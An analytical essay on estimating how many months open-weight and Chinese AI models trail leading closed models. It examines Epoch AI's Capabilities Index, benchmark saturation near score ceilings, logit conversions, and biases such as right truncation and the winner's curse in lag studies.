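In May, Epoch AI described the lag as slightly larger than the three months it found in October. Half of that increase comes from rounding, because Epoch AI rounded the October figure down from 3.5 months to 3 for the headline. The remaining half-month is well within the interval around the October estimate.

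The first estimate also covers a much longer period than the second, almost three years compared with five months, and the April 2024 break falls near the middle of it. If the score gap had been constant through that first period, the lag would have been nearly twice as long at the start as at the end, and the average would match neither. But the gap varied, and by the October method it closed for a while in 2024, when Llama 3.1-405B was statistically level with the best closed model. A short period after January 2026 could differ from a three-year average simply because the lag fluctuates.

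The change in averaging also matters. In October, Epoch AI measured the time between the two frontiers reaching each score and averaged over the scores. In May, it measured the lag on each day and averaged over the days. The two methods would agree if both frontiers had risen at the same steady rate, but averaging over days gives much more weight to a period when scores hardly moved.

GPT-4 is the clearest case. It came out in March 2023, and almost a year passed before another closed model, Claude 3 Opus, beat it by less than one point. By Epoch AI's count, open models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. An average over scores gives that first year little weight because closed models improved by less than a point. An average over days would include all 14 months, about two-fifths of the whole period, during which the lag kept growing until it reached 14 months. The October estimate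 would probably have been noticeably longer under the May method, and if so, the lag may have fallen between the two periods.

The two published averages can't show whether the lag rose or fell. To find out, Epoch AI would need to apply the same method to both periods.

### How the matching rule removes two months

Both estimates imply that the frontier advances 24 points a year (7 points in 3.5 months, or 8 points in four months). That is implausible, because Epoch AI's own fit gives 15.5 points a year, with an interval of 13 to 18. The cause is probably the matching rule, which can count an open model as having caught up while its score is still lower.

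For the May estimate, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day with earlier closed record-holders. It refitted the index on random samples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. The lag for that day was the time since the most recent date on which the open model was level with the closed record-holder of that date. Epoch AI reports that the average lag would be six months instead of four if it required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's.

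The six-month lag agrees well with the conversion, since gaining 8 points at 15.5 points a year takes 6.2 months. The looser rule shortens the lag by two months, which has the same effect as adding about two and a half points to the open model's published score, because closed models gain that much in two months.

Two models in the May data illustrate the stricter lag. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, and it scored 159.4. The best open-weight model at the time, Kimi K2.6, had been released three days earlier and scored 151.6, which was 7.8 points lower. Closed models had first passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 153.5. The lag on 23 April was therefore 156 days, or 5.1 months. By 28 May, the last day of Epoch AI's period, it had grown to 6.3 months because neither frontier had advanced. Dividing the 7.8-point gap by 15.5 points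 a year gives 6.0 months, which is between those two lags.

The division slightly overestimates the lag on 23 April because Gemini 3 Pro scored almost 2 points higher than Kimi K2.6. Closed models gained 5.9 points in those 156 days, a rate of 13.8 points a year. The looser rule can be imitated by adding 2.5 points to Kimi K2.6's score. The first closed model at that level is GPT-5.2 Pro, from 11 December, which reduces the lag on 23 April to 4.4 months.

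The estimated lag for a single model can depend heavily on the rule used, as it does for Llama 3.1-405B. In the October data, it scored 128.1, against 128.4 for GPT-4o and 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. Based on the scores alone, its lag on release was 71 days, the time since GPT-4o's release, but under the statistical rule it was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had no lag.

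Readers can't apply the 5% test themselves by looking at the published intervals. In the May data, Kimi K2.6's 90% interval (148.4 to 159.3) overlaps with GPT-5.5 Pro's, which starts at 155.8, but this doesn't show that the open model has caught up, because much of the uncertainty is probably shared by all models. Even GPT-5, whose published score is fixed at 150, has an interval from 146.4 to 157.6 in the same data, which suggests that the whole scale moved from one refit to the next. Comparing two models within the same refit cancels any movement they share.

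Under a rule based on statistical significance, noisier scores shorten the estimated lag. With few benchmark results, even a clearly weaker model can come out ahead in 5% of the samples and so count as level. As results accumulate, the same model may stop counting as level, which lengthens the estimated lag even though neither model has changed.

The right rule depends on the purpose. Someone worried about a dangerous capability might reasonably want the earliest date on which open models could plausibly have it, which favours the looser rule. Someone claiming that open models have definitely caught up should require the open model to be ahead in perhaps 95% of the samples, which would presumably give a lag of more than six months. The Bayesian version of the index makes such a threshold easier to state. Claude Opus 5.5 has a 28% probability of being more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so it would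 count as level under a 5% rule, while Claude Fable 5.1, at 1%, would not.

### When refitting moves the scores

October's 7-point gap and May's 8-point gap are also in different units. In October, Epoch AI described its average gap as similar to the one between o3 and GPT-5. Its data then put o3 at 144.2, almost 6 points below GPT-5. By May, o3 was at 147.3, less than 3 points below GPT-5. A reader who used the October comparison to picture the May gap would misjudge it by a factor of about two.

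This may be partly because Epoch AI changed what it scores. In the October data, it scored different settings of the same model separately, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 136.2 to 139.1 depending on how long it could reason. In the May data, the model has a single score of 142.0. New benchmark results also changed the fit.

o3 came out on 16 April 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, so an open-weight model that exactly matched o3 on the day of GPT-5's release would have been 3.7 months behind in both versions of the index. Its score gap would have been 5.8 points in the October version and 2.7 in the May version. Between the two releases, the frontier rose at 19 points a year in the first and 9 in the second.

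Refitting the index can also widen the gap. In the September 2026 data, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, so the gap between them widens from 7.8 points to 10.7. Gemini 3 Pro was still the first closed model to pass Kimi K2.6, so the lag on 23 April remained 5.1 months. Dividing the new gap by 15.5 points a year, a rate from a different version of the index, would misleadingly give 8.3 months.

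The lag is stable only while the models stay in the same order, and Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4o switched places. In the October data, Llama was 0.4 points below GPT-4o, which came out 71 days before it. In the September 2026 data, Llama is 0.2 points above GPT-4o, and the first closed model to beat it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 33 days before Llama. Changes of less than one point in the two scores cut the strict lag from 71 days to 33.

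### Why the measured lag may be too short

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the index, even read carefully, may understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. One is that open-weight developers may tune their models harder to public tests, which would explain why those models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. At 15.5 points a year, each point this tuning adds to an open model's score, relative to closed models, shortens the estimated lag by a little over three weeks.

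The other reason is that the index includes only models with enough public benchmark results, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. They may hold a model back for safety, for commercial reasons or to avoid helping competitors. Open-weight developers also finish models before they publish them, but if closed developers wait three months longer to release theirs, the lag between what the laboratories can do is three months longer than the lag in public releases.

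Missing results can also make the lag look too long. In October 2025 Epoch AI had no scores for several recent open-weight models, and its open frontier ended with DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version. It warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, and expected models such as gpt-oss-120b to improve on DeepSeek-R1. In later data, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.7, slightly below DeepSeek-R1's 142.0, but a July 2025 version of Qwen3 scored 144.8. Closed models passed DeepSeek-R1's score in December 2024 and Qwen3's in April 2025, so including Qwen3 shortens the October 2025 lag by four months, which equals the average lag Epoch AI reported the following May.

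## Benchmarks near their ceiling: MMLU, GSM8K and the narrowing US–China score gap

Most published comparisons use single tests with a maximum score. The gap between two models' scores on such a test narrows as they approach that maximum, whether or not the weaker model is catching up. In a well-known example, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* reported the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on four tests, in percentage points.

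| Test | Content | US lead, end of 2023 | US lead, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | College-level questions with charts, maps and other images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | 164 short programming problems | 31.6 | 3.7 |

The record scores on MMLU, MATH and HumanEval had reached 92.3%, 97.9% and 100% by the time Scientific American cited the MMLU figures and wrote that the American lead in model quality had disappeared. The lead on those tests would have shrunk even if Chinese models had stayed the same number of months behind.

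### Where the S-curve comes from

Epoch AI's index assumes that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) derives such a curve from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. That practice makes sense only if the number of right answers captures everything the test can reveal about a model's ability.

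Take two answer sheets that differ only in that one has question A right and B wrong, and the other has B right and A wrong. The totals are equal, so the relative likelihood of the two sheets can't depend on the model's ability. That relative likelihood is the odds of getting A right divided by the odds of getting B right. If A's odds are three times B's for a weak model, they must be three times B's for a strong one too. In logarithms, the logits of the two questions always differ by the same amount. Every question then has the same curve, shifted left or right by its difficulty z:

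chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − z))),

where θ is the model's ability. The argument also assumes that, for a model of given ability, the answers to different questions are independent.

The derivation measures ability in logits from the start, so it can't show that ability in some other sense rises steadily in logits. Lewis's doubts about the scale still apply. A whole benchmark also mixes easy and hard questions, which makes its curve flatter than the curve for one question. Still, the logistic curve is a reasonable first approximation, and on it equal gains in logits add fewer points as the score nears 100%. Starting from 50%, four successive gains of one logit take the score to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so the first adds 23 points and the fourth adds 3.

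### The same lag at different heights

If the leading country's frontier rises by 2 logits a year and the trailing country stays six months behind, the gap between them stays at 1 logit.

| Leading score | Trailing score | Score gap, points | Days the frontier takes to gain one point at the leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26.9% | 23.1 | 7 |
| 62% | 37.5% | 24.5 | 8 |
| 80% | 59.5% | 20.5 | 11 |
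| 90% | 76.8% | 13.2 | 20 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 38 |
| 98% | 94.7% | 3.3 | 93 |
| 99% | 97.3% | 1.7 | 184 |

The frontier score takes about two years to rise from 62% to 99%. In that time the gap falls from 24.5 points to 1.7, but the trailing country's time lag stays the same.

The score gap can shrink even while the lag doubles. Suppose the frontier score rises from 62% to 98% over about 20 months, while the lag grows from 6 months to 12. The trailing country ends 2 logits behind with a score of 86.9%, so the gap falls from 24.5 points to 11.1. The trailing country falls steadily behind in capability, gaining only 1.4 logits a year against the leader's 2, but by the end its score is rising by 16 points a year and the leader's by only 4. As in the slow-down case, the leader's score rises more slowly, but here the cause is the test's ceiling, and the leader's capability keeps growing at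 the same pace.

### How errors grow

The last column of the table also shows that a one-point error changes the lag by about a week when the trailing model scores 50% and by about three months when it scores 98%.

Sampling error partly offsets this because it shrinks near the ceiling. For a score p on a test with n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 questions, that is 1.6 points at 50% and 0.4 points at 98%. Converted to time, these errors are 12 days and 41 days, so the uncertainty grows by a factor of between three and four instead of thirteen.

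Other errors don't shrink as scores near the ceiling. Stanford HAI notes that developers' published MMLU scores sometimes differ by as much as five points from those academic researchers later measure. At 2 logits a year, a five-point gap corresponds to a little over a month between 48% and 53%, but almost eight months between 93% and 98%.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level the test seems to allow. When the top models are indistinguishable at a low score, the paper calls this stagnation, because a new kind of model may separate the field again. On 60 text benchmarks, the researchers compared the spread of the top five scores with the expected error, and rated 29 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. Tests with more questions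 tended to be less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

The count of 29 depends on how the method treats test size. The method uses the square root of the number of questions, so 1,000 questions count as about 32, which keeps a few very large tests from dominating. Using the full number instead moved more than 80% of the benchmarks to a different band on the five-band saturation scale, though their ranking stayed much the same.

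### The mirror image near zero

The curve is just as flat at the bottom. When the frontier score is 2%, a country six months behind scores 0.7%, so the gap is 1.3 points. If the lag never changes, the gap widens until the two scores are equally far from 50%, one above and one below, and then narrows. On a hard new test, the leader will therefore tend to appear to pull away at first, before the others appear to catch up.

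FrontierMath scores were near zero at first. Stanford HAI lists five leading models from 2024 with scores between 0% and 2%, followed by OpenAI's o3 at 25.2%. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Medium 3 both round to 0% on FrontierMath, although they are almost 7 points apart on the Capabilities Index. That gap equals about five months of frontier progress at the rate since April 2024.

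On multiple-choice tests, the lower flat part of the score curve is at the level expected from random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. RoBERTa, one of the first models tested on MMLU, scored only 27.9%.

### How much of the US–China narrowing is real

The AI Index reports the American leads in points but not the pairs of scores behind them. A lead in points still sets a minimum lead in logits, because the logistic curve is steepest at 50%. A gap of g (written as a fraction) is at least 2 × ln((1 + g)/(1 − g)) logits. We can use that minimum to calculate how high the American score would have to be at the end of 2024 for an unchanged lead in logits to produce a gap in points as small as the one reported.

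| Test | Minimum US lead, end of 2023, logits | US score needed for the ceiling to explain the whole narrowing | Highest score in the AI Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.71 | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| MMMU | 0.54 | 85.5% | 78.2% |
| MATH | 0.99 | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| HumanEval | 1.31 | 98.6% | 100% |

On MMLU, MMMU and MATH, the top American score was too low for the curve's flattening near the ceiling to explain the narrowing by itself, so Chinese models did come closer in logits. HumanEval can't show whether they did. The remaining American lead of 3.7 points is six problems out of 164, and because the leader scored 100%, that difference is compatible with a logit lead of any size.

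The conclusion for MATH depends heavily on the assumption that a perfect model would score 100%. If faulty questions made just over 1% of the marks unattainable, the scores would be consistent with an unchanged lead. For MMLU, that share would have to be more than 7%.

MMMU is the most useful of the four benchmarks because neither country's best score was near the ceiling. The best American score rose from 59.4% to 78.2%, and subtracting the reported leads puts the best Chinese score at 45.9% and then 70.1%. The lead fell by 40% in points but by only 22% in logits, from 0.55 to 0.43. Had it stayed at 0.55 logits, the lead in points would still have dropped from 13.5 to 10.7. So about half of the narrowing comes from the shape of the logistic curve, and the other half from China catching up. If American scores rose steadily in logits during 2024, they passed 70.1% between five and six months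 before the end of the year, which leaves China a long way from parity.

Epoch AI has measured the lag directly on its Capabilities Index. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch averages the lag across days, as in the May 2026 estimate for open-weight models, but treats scores within one index point as equal.

No Chinese model passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024. The lag was therefore at least nine and a half months at the end of 2023, and it peaked at 14 months. In the October 2025 version of the index, DeepSeek-V3's lookback date was 12 September 2024, so the lag at the end of 2024 was about three and a half months, close to the minimum in Epoch AI's range.

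Chinese models closed more than half of their time lag in 2024. Part of this came from the long pause in frontier progress after GPT-4, because a small improvement was enough to make up all the months of the pause. The lag still shrank by much less than the MMLU gap, which fell by 98%. The catching up also didn't last. In data running to December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

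The US–China gap also narrowed during 2024 on Arena, where ratings are based on votes and have no ceiling. The American lead fell from 9.3% of the rating in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. By March 2026 it was 2.7%, a gap that Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) describes as "effectively closed". The same page describes the 3.3% gap between open and closed models as having "reopened".

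Percentages of a chess-style rating mean little because the zero point is arbitrary. A lead of 2.7% is about 40 rating points, at which the American model would be expected to win roughly 56% of the votes between the two. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the lead to 1.6% without changing that expected share.

The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the gap fell from "17.5-31.6 percentage points" to 2.7%. The first figures are differences in the share of questions answered correctly, while the 2.7% is a share of an Arena rating, so the comparison is meaningless.

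### GSM8K as history

GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, no longer distinguishes leading models from one another. Its score history is still useful because it is complete. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) reports that models went from GPT-3.5's score in December 2022 to effectively solving the test within 16 months.

In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92% in March 2023. Llama 2-70B, the best open-weight model in that data in July 2023, scored 70%, and Mixtral 8x7B scored 74% in December. The gap narrowed from 22 points to 18 while the lag grew from four months to nine. Before GPT-4, no closed model in the data scored between 74% and 92%, so the lag in both months was the time since GPT-4's release.

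In 2024, GSM8K scores bunched together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97.7% with a special prompting method, and several models from Mistral, Meta and Qwen scored around 96%. Models a point or two apart could differ greatly in general capability. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 91%, one point below GPT-4, but is 6 points below it on the Capabilities Index. Its GSM8K score may partly reflect skill at this kind of problem. It may also reflect training on the questions, since Stanford HAI mentions a study by the company Scale that found significant contamination of many models' GSM8K results.

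Lags taken from saturated tests need care too. RedMonk found that open models took 18 months to match GPT-4 on MMLU but at most seven to match GPT-4o, and concluded that the cycle seems to be getting shorter. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4o scored 88.0% fourteen months later. Open models reached the first score around September 2024 and the second by December. The drop from 18 months to seven comes almost entirely from a 1.6-point gain that took closed models fourteen months. That gain is well within the disagreement between developers' and academics' MMLU scores, so the two lags are poor evidence that the cycle is getting shorter, although it may be.

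### Logits and the true ceiling

Converting scores to logits before subtracting them removes the effect of the curve, as it did for MMMU. The resulting gap is in logits, so the analyst still needs the frontier's rate of progress in logits to convert it to months. The method doesn't work for a score of 100%, which has no finite logit.

The ordinary logit also takes 0% and 100% as the limits, and both can be wrong. If guessing yields a score of c and a perfect model would get d, the corrected version is

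ln((p − c) / (d − p)).

When scores are near the ceiling, d, small changes in d greatly change the estimated time lag. If the ceiling is 100%, models scoring 96% and 94% are 0.43 logits apart, or about two and a half months at 2 logits a year. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong and a perfect model would score 97%, the same models are 1.12 logits apart, or nearly seven months.

It is hard to estimate d, the distance between the benchmark's ceiling and 100%. Truong and colleagues put the share of invalid GSM8K questions at about 5%, yet the expert labels they used for their tests mark 88 of 997 questions, almost 9%, as invalid. Stanford HAI's 2026 summary cites a review that found 42%. Most of that 42% can't be due to wrong answer keys, because models could hardly score 97.7% on such a test unless they had learned the wrong answers. "Invalid" also covers ambiguous wording and faulty marking,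 and a model may still get credit for an ambiguous question. The invalid share is therefore only a rough guide to d.

Invalid questions can also change how models rank, and time lags depend on that ranking. In one comparison, DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest GSM8K score but rose to second place after reviewers dealt with the invalid questions. An analyst who used the original scores to estimate when open models caught up would have matched R1 to closed models that were far too old.

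Truong and colleagues propose a method for finding flawed benchmark questions. It assumes that a test measures one ability, so models that do well overall should also do better on each question, and it flags questions that break this pattern. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. The method can also flag a sound question that needs a different skill, so experts still have to check each flagged question.

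### Dropping tests, joining them, or starting again each era

Dropping saturated tests is simpler and removes the worst compression, but it breaks the time series because each replacement starts low on its own curve. It can also bias the result, because a test is more likely to look saturated once the trailing side has caught up, so the remaining tests tend to be those that still show a gap. New tests can also saturate quickly. Akhtar and colleagues rated 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old as saturated.

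Epoch AI joins many tests on one scale, so hard tests can still separate models after easy ones reach their ceiling. This makes its US–China lag better evidence than the four score gaps. The joined scale still assumes that one number describes a model, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on an image-based one. The paper also warns that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because most models are still on the flat bottom of the curve there. It notes that errors in a test can hold scores below 100%, but its formula has no separate term for this limit, so a strong model held at 96% by bad answer keys may look weaker than it is.

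In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the period since 2022 into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and choose a new set of about four benchmarks for each. Within an era, they set the best result to 100, score every other model relative to it, and average the tests with equal weight. They then measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era.

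The early-scaling era began with GPT-3.5 Turbo at 75.7 and Llama 2-70B at 39.9, a gap of 35.8 points. The reasoning era began with a gap of 12.1 points, which an updated DeepSeek-R1 closed in 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time taken to close the gap halves with each era.

Using new tests avoids benchmarks that everyone solved years ago, but setting the best result to 100 doesn't make the score curve linear. It multiplies all the scores on a test by one number, so a 10-point gap becomes 20 if the best model scored 50%, and stays about 10 if the best model scored 98%. The starting gaps of 35.8 and 12.1 come from different tests with different multipliers, so little can be learned from comparing their sizes. Scores also bunch together at the end of an era. Cloutier and colleagues treat DeepSeek V3,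 released seven months after GPT-4o, as having matched it, although DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5.

The closing times are more robust than the gaps, but there are only three of them, and they depend on which model is chosen to start each era. Cloutier and colleagues start the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the turning point, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own tests. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so starting the era with GPT-5.2 means the closing time fell by about 30% from the reasoning era instead of by nearly half.

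## Timing when open models pass each score: a study of 17 benchmarks

The three closing times from SemiAnalysis depend heavily on which closed model each one is measured from. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle and a co-author, 2026) reduces that dependence by collecting about 110 such times from 17 benchmarks. It sets a series of scores and records when closed and open-weight models first reached each one, so it never divides a score gap by a rate. Håvard Tveit Ihle runs WeirdML, the coding test that showed no speed-up in Epoch AI's analysis.

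### Starting and stopping the clocks

On most of the benchmarks, the thresholds are 5%, 10%, 15% and so on. The lag at each threshold is the time from the release of the first closed model to pass it to the release of the first open-weight model to do so. METR's test has thresholds in minutes of task length instead of percentages. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI, the thresholds are closer together because several models had similar scores.

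OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and it set new records on several benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 passed several of the same thresholds when it came out on 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) later. If the same two models produce lags at several thresholds on one benchmark, the study counts only one of those lags, but the pair can still supply a data point on each benchmark.

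One open model can produce several different lags if it is the first open model to pass scores that closed models reached at different times. A reader asked Ihle what would happen if DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, scored 40% or 52% on ARC-AGI-2 in an official test. Ihle agreed that this would produce a lag of five months behind closed models from November 2025 and lags of eight or nine months behind Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro. Only the five-month figure is the new model's own lag. The longer ones show how long open models had remained below the lower scores. For the same reason, the study includes a lag of about 10 months for Kimi K2.5, although Ihle says the model itself was less far behind.

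The average clock therefore tends to be longer than the lag on the day an open model comes out. Suppose closed models reach 30%, 35%, 40% and 45% on the first days of January, February, March and April, and no open model reaches 30% until one scores 45% on 1 July. That model's lag is three months, but the clocks for the four scores stop at six, five, four and three months, an average of 4.5. This is about halfway between the lag just before the release and the lag just after it.

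### Longer lags on private tests, and growing since January 2025

In late May 2026, open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. Epoch AI's four-month average for early 2026 is at the low end of the range for public benchmarks.

The lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out. It had been much longer before then and has grown since. TIME reported in 2024 that Epoch AI put open models about a year behind, and that Llama 3.1-405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Counting only Chinese open models makes little difference to the results since July 2024, when Llama 3.1 came out, but gives notably longer lags before then.

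The private and public benchmarks show essentially the same trend, although no benchmark is in both groups. Ihle and the co-author take this as a sign, though not proof, that the trend is real. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, also found a widening gap, according to Brand and Lambert (2026) in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. CAISI used tests from five domains and compared American models with Chinese ones, which is a slightly different split.

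### One lag, two possible dates

The 4.3-month lag between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 is forward-looking if plotted at September 2024, when the wait began, and backward-looking if plotted at January 2025, when it ended. The choice of date doesn't change the length of any lag, but it can change the trend.

Nobody can measure the forward-looking lag yet for today's best closed models. Leaving out the thresholds that open models haven't passed makes recent forward-looking lags look too short. Suppose, for example, that open models always take 4 months to catch up on one kind of test and 12 months on another. Suppose also that closed models pass one new threshold on each kind every six months, and that an analyst looks at the data on 1 December 2026.

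| Date closed models pass the thresholds | Quick test, months | Slow test, months | Average of finished clocks, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 July 2025 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 January 2026 | 4 | Still running, 11 so far | 4 |
| 1 July 2026 | 4 | Still running, 5 so far | 4 |

The forward-looking average seems to halve, although open models are catching up as slowly as before. Sorting the clocks by the date they stop removes this false trend. If closed models had been passing thresholds at the same pace in earlier years, the clocks stopping in 2025 would have run for 12, 4, 12 and 4 months, as would those stopping in 2026, and the average would be 8 months in both years. Ihle and the co-author chose the backward-looking date for this reason.

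Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how long a disease takes to produce symptoms. Early in an epidemic, people with long incubation periods haven't fallen ill yet, so they are missing from the data. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) call this right truncation and review ways to correct for it in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*. In *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) cite an early estimate of the COVID-19 incubation period that rose from 3.49 days to 4.69 after correction. This raised the estimated quarantine needed to catch 99% of cases from 10 days to 14.

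Charniga and colleagues generally recommend using forward-looking delays and correcting for the unfinished ones. That should be easier with AI models than with patients, because the analyst can see which delays are unfinished. In the table, the delay that began in January 2026 will last at least 11 months, and a statistical method can use that minimum instead of discarding the case.

### Why the lag could dip and then grow after o1-preview

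Backward-looking lags have their own bias, which Charniga and colleagues call dynamical bias, when the number of new intervals starting changes over time. In a growing epidemic, most infections are recent, so short incubation periods are overrepresented among people who fall ill today, while in a shrinking epidemic long ones are.

A burst of progress by closed models can have the same effect. Suppose closed models had passed new thresholds on three tests of each kind in the table on 1 July 2024, instead of one. Open models would catch up on the three quick tests that November and on the three slow ones in July 2025.

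| Half-year in which the clocks stop | Clocks, months | Average, months |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 12, 4 | 8 |
| Second half of 2024 | 12, 4, 4, 4 | 6 |
| First half of 2025 | 12, 4 | 8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 12, 12, 12, 4 | 10 |
| First half of 2026 | 12, 4 | 8 |

The average lag falls to 6 months and then rises to 10, even though open models take as long as before to catch up on both kinds of test. The study's dip in January 2025 came four months after o1-preview, when open models' quickest catch-ups with reasoning models would have occurred. Private and public benchmarks would show the same pattern because both depend on the same model releases, so their agreement doesn't rule this explanation out.

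WeirdML shows how the dip can leave out a slow catch-up. Ihle analysed the test in an earlier post, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), shortly before GPT-5 came out. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on it, with Llama 3.1-405B. DeepSeek-R1 followed o1-preview by only four months, but neither it nor its May 2025 update reached the level of OpenAI's o1 models on these tasks. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 then only roughly matched DeepSeek, so open models still hadn't caught up eleven months after o1-preview.

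That unfinished wait was the post's main evidence that the lag wasn't shrinking, although Ihle called any conclusion tentative because there was so little data. A chart of finished backward-looking lags would have left the wait out. Tests on which R1 matched o1-preview appear in such a chart as lags of 4.3 months, dated January 2025. The WeirdML thresholds that R1 missed don't appear until an open model passes them, and then they appear at that later date as lags of more than 11 months.

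Open models probably took over a year to match o1 on WeirdML. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page lists that open model, released on 29 September 2025, with a score of 39%, below the 43.2% that Ihle describes as comparable to o1. Another open model may have done better by then.

The burst probably doesn't explain the whole trend. The study's lag was still growing in May 2026, twenty months after o1-preview, so the burst could explain all of that growth only if open models were very slow to match the scores it produced. CAISI's result also suggests real divergence. But the increase since January 2025 likely exaggerates how much slower open developers have become at matching a given closed model, because the lag was unusually low at that point.

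### Errors in the start and stop dates

Few benchmarks include every important model. If testers skipped the closed model that would have passed a threshold first, the start date is too late and the measured lag is too short, while skipping the first open model makes the end date too late and the lag too long. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, one reader pointed out that the latest result for an open model was Kimi K2.5's, from January 2026.

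Ihle and the co-author rejected a data point if a missing major model would probably have changed the lag significantly. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and the researchers overruled some of them, always to accept a point it had rejected. The model's written justification for each judgement is public, so readers can check the process, but it still relies on guessing how models would have scored on tests they never took.

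Filling in missing scores with another tester's results creates a different problem. The same reader noted that CAISI had scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 46% on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI's scores for two closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, were about six points below their official ones. Comparing CAISI's score for the open model with official scores for closed ones could therefore make the open model appear to miss a threshold it would have passed in official testing. Ihle was reluctant to use the CAISI results because the test settings differed.

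The study also has a bias that its authors call the winner's curse. Scores contain random error, so the first model to pass a threshold often does so by luck. Suppose five closed models and one open model all have a true score of 43%, with a typical error of 2 points. The chance that at least one closed model scores above 45% is about 58%, compared with 16% for the open model. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so the first closed-model pass is sometimes recorded too early, which makes the lag look longer.

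Random error can also differ between open and closed models. According to the *WeirdML* page, most models get at least five runs on each of its 17 tasks, but o3-pro, Claude 4 Opus and GPT-4.5, all closed models, got two because of their cost. Two runs leave about 1.6 times as much run-to-run error as five. Ihle and the co-author suggest that Epoch AI's statistical model could help estimate how much lucky scores matter, but they did not try this.

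Self-reported scores mostly affect the older part of the trend. Developers reported about 70% of the GSM8K scores and most of the MMLU scores themselves, and the MMLU scores used different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. This matters most for MMLU's thresholds near the ceiling. Only six of the 17 benchmarks have one independent tester who ran every model in a comparable way. Three are public (GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME) and three are private (WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons).

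Newer data can have the same weakness. For Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of expert-level questions, Epoch AI's data contained almost no Chinese open models. The researchers added five from public or self-reported sources, and every stop date on that benchmark comes from those five models. If developers reported flattering scores, the measured lag is too short.

Poor hosting can lower an open model's score. Owners of private tests don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer, so some use a copy of the model hosted by another company that promises not to keep the data. That company may run it with bugs or faulty settings. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025) quotes Ihle's WeirdML results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model scored 35.5% when a routing service chose the host, mostly Groq, and 40.2% when hosted by Fireworks.

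The difference is almost one threshold. On the curve Epoch AI fitted to WeirdML, it equals about 2.5 points on the Capabilities Index, or two months of frontier progress at the rate since April 2024. Hosts fix such problems, and Willison (2025) notes that Artificial Analysis updated its comparison of gpt-oss-120b hosts after several had fixed theirs. But a private benchmark that tested a model only once, in its first week, would keep the lower score.

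### Why private tests might show twice the lag

Ihle and the co-author think the lag is almost twice as long as public benchmarks indicate. Open developers may tune their models more heavily to public tests, as Epoch AI also suggests, or fail to remove the questions from their training data. Nathan Lambert makes a milder argument in the newsletter Interconnects. He presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than closed American ones do, but he calls it naive to attribute their position to that alone, since their models are strong. He also lists WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 among the tests on which open models are very far behind.

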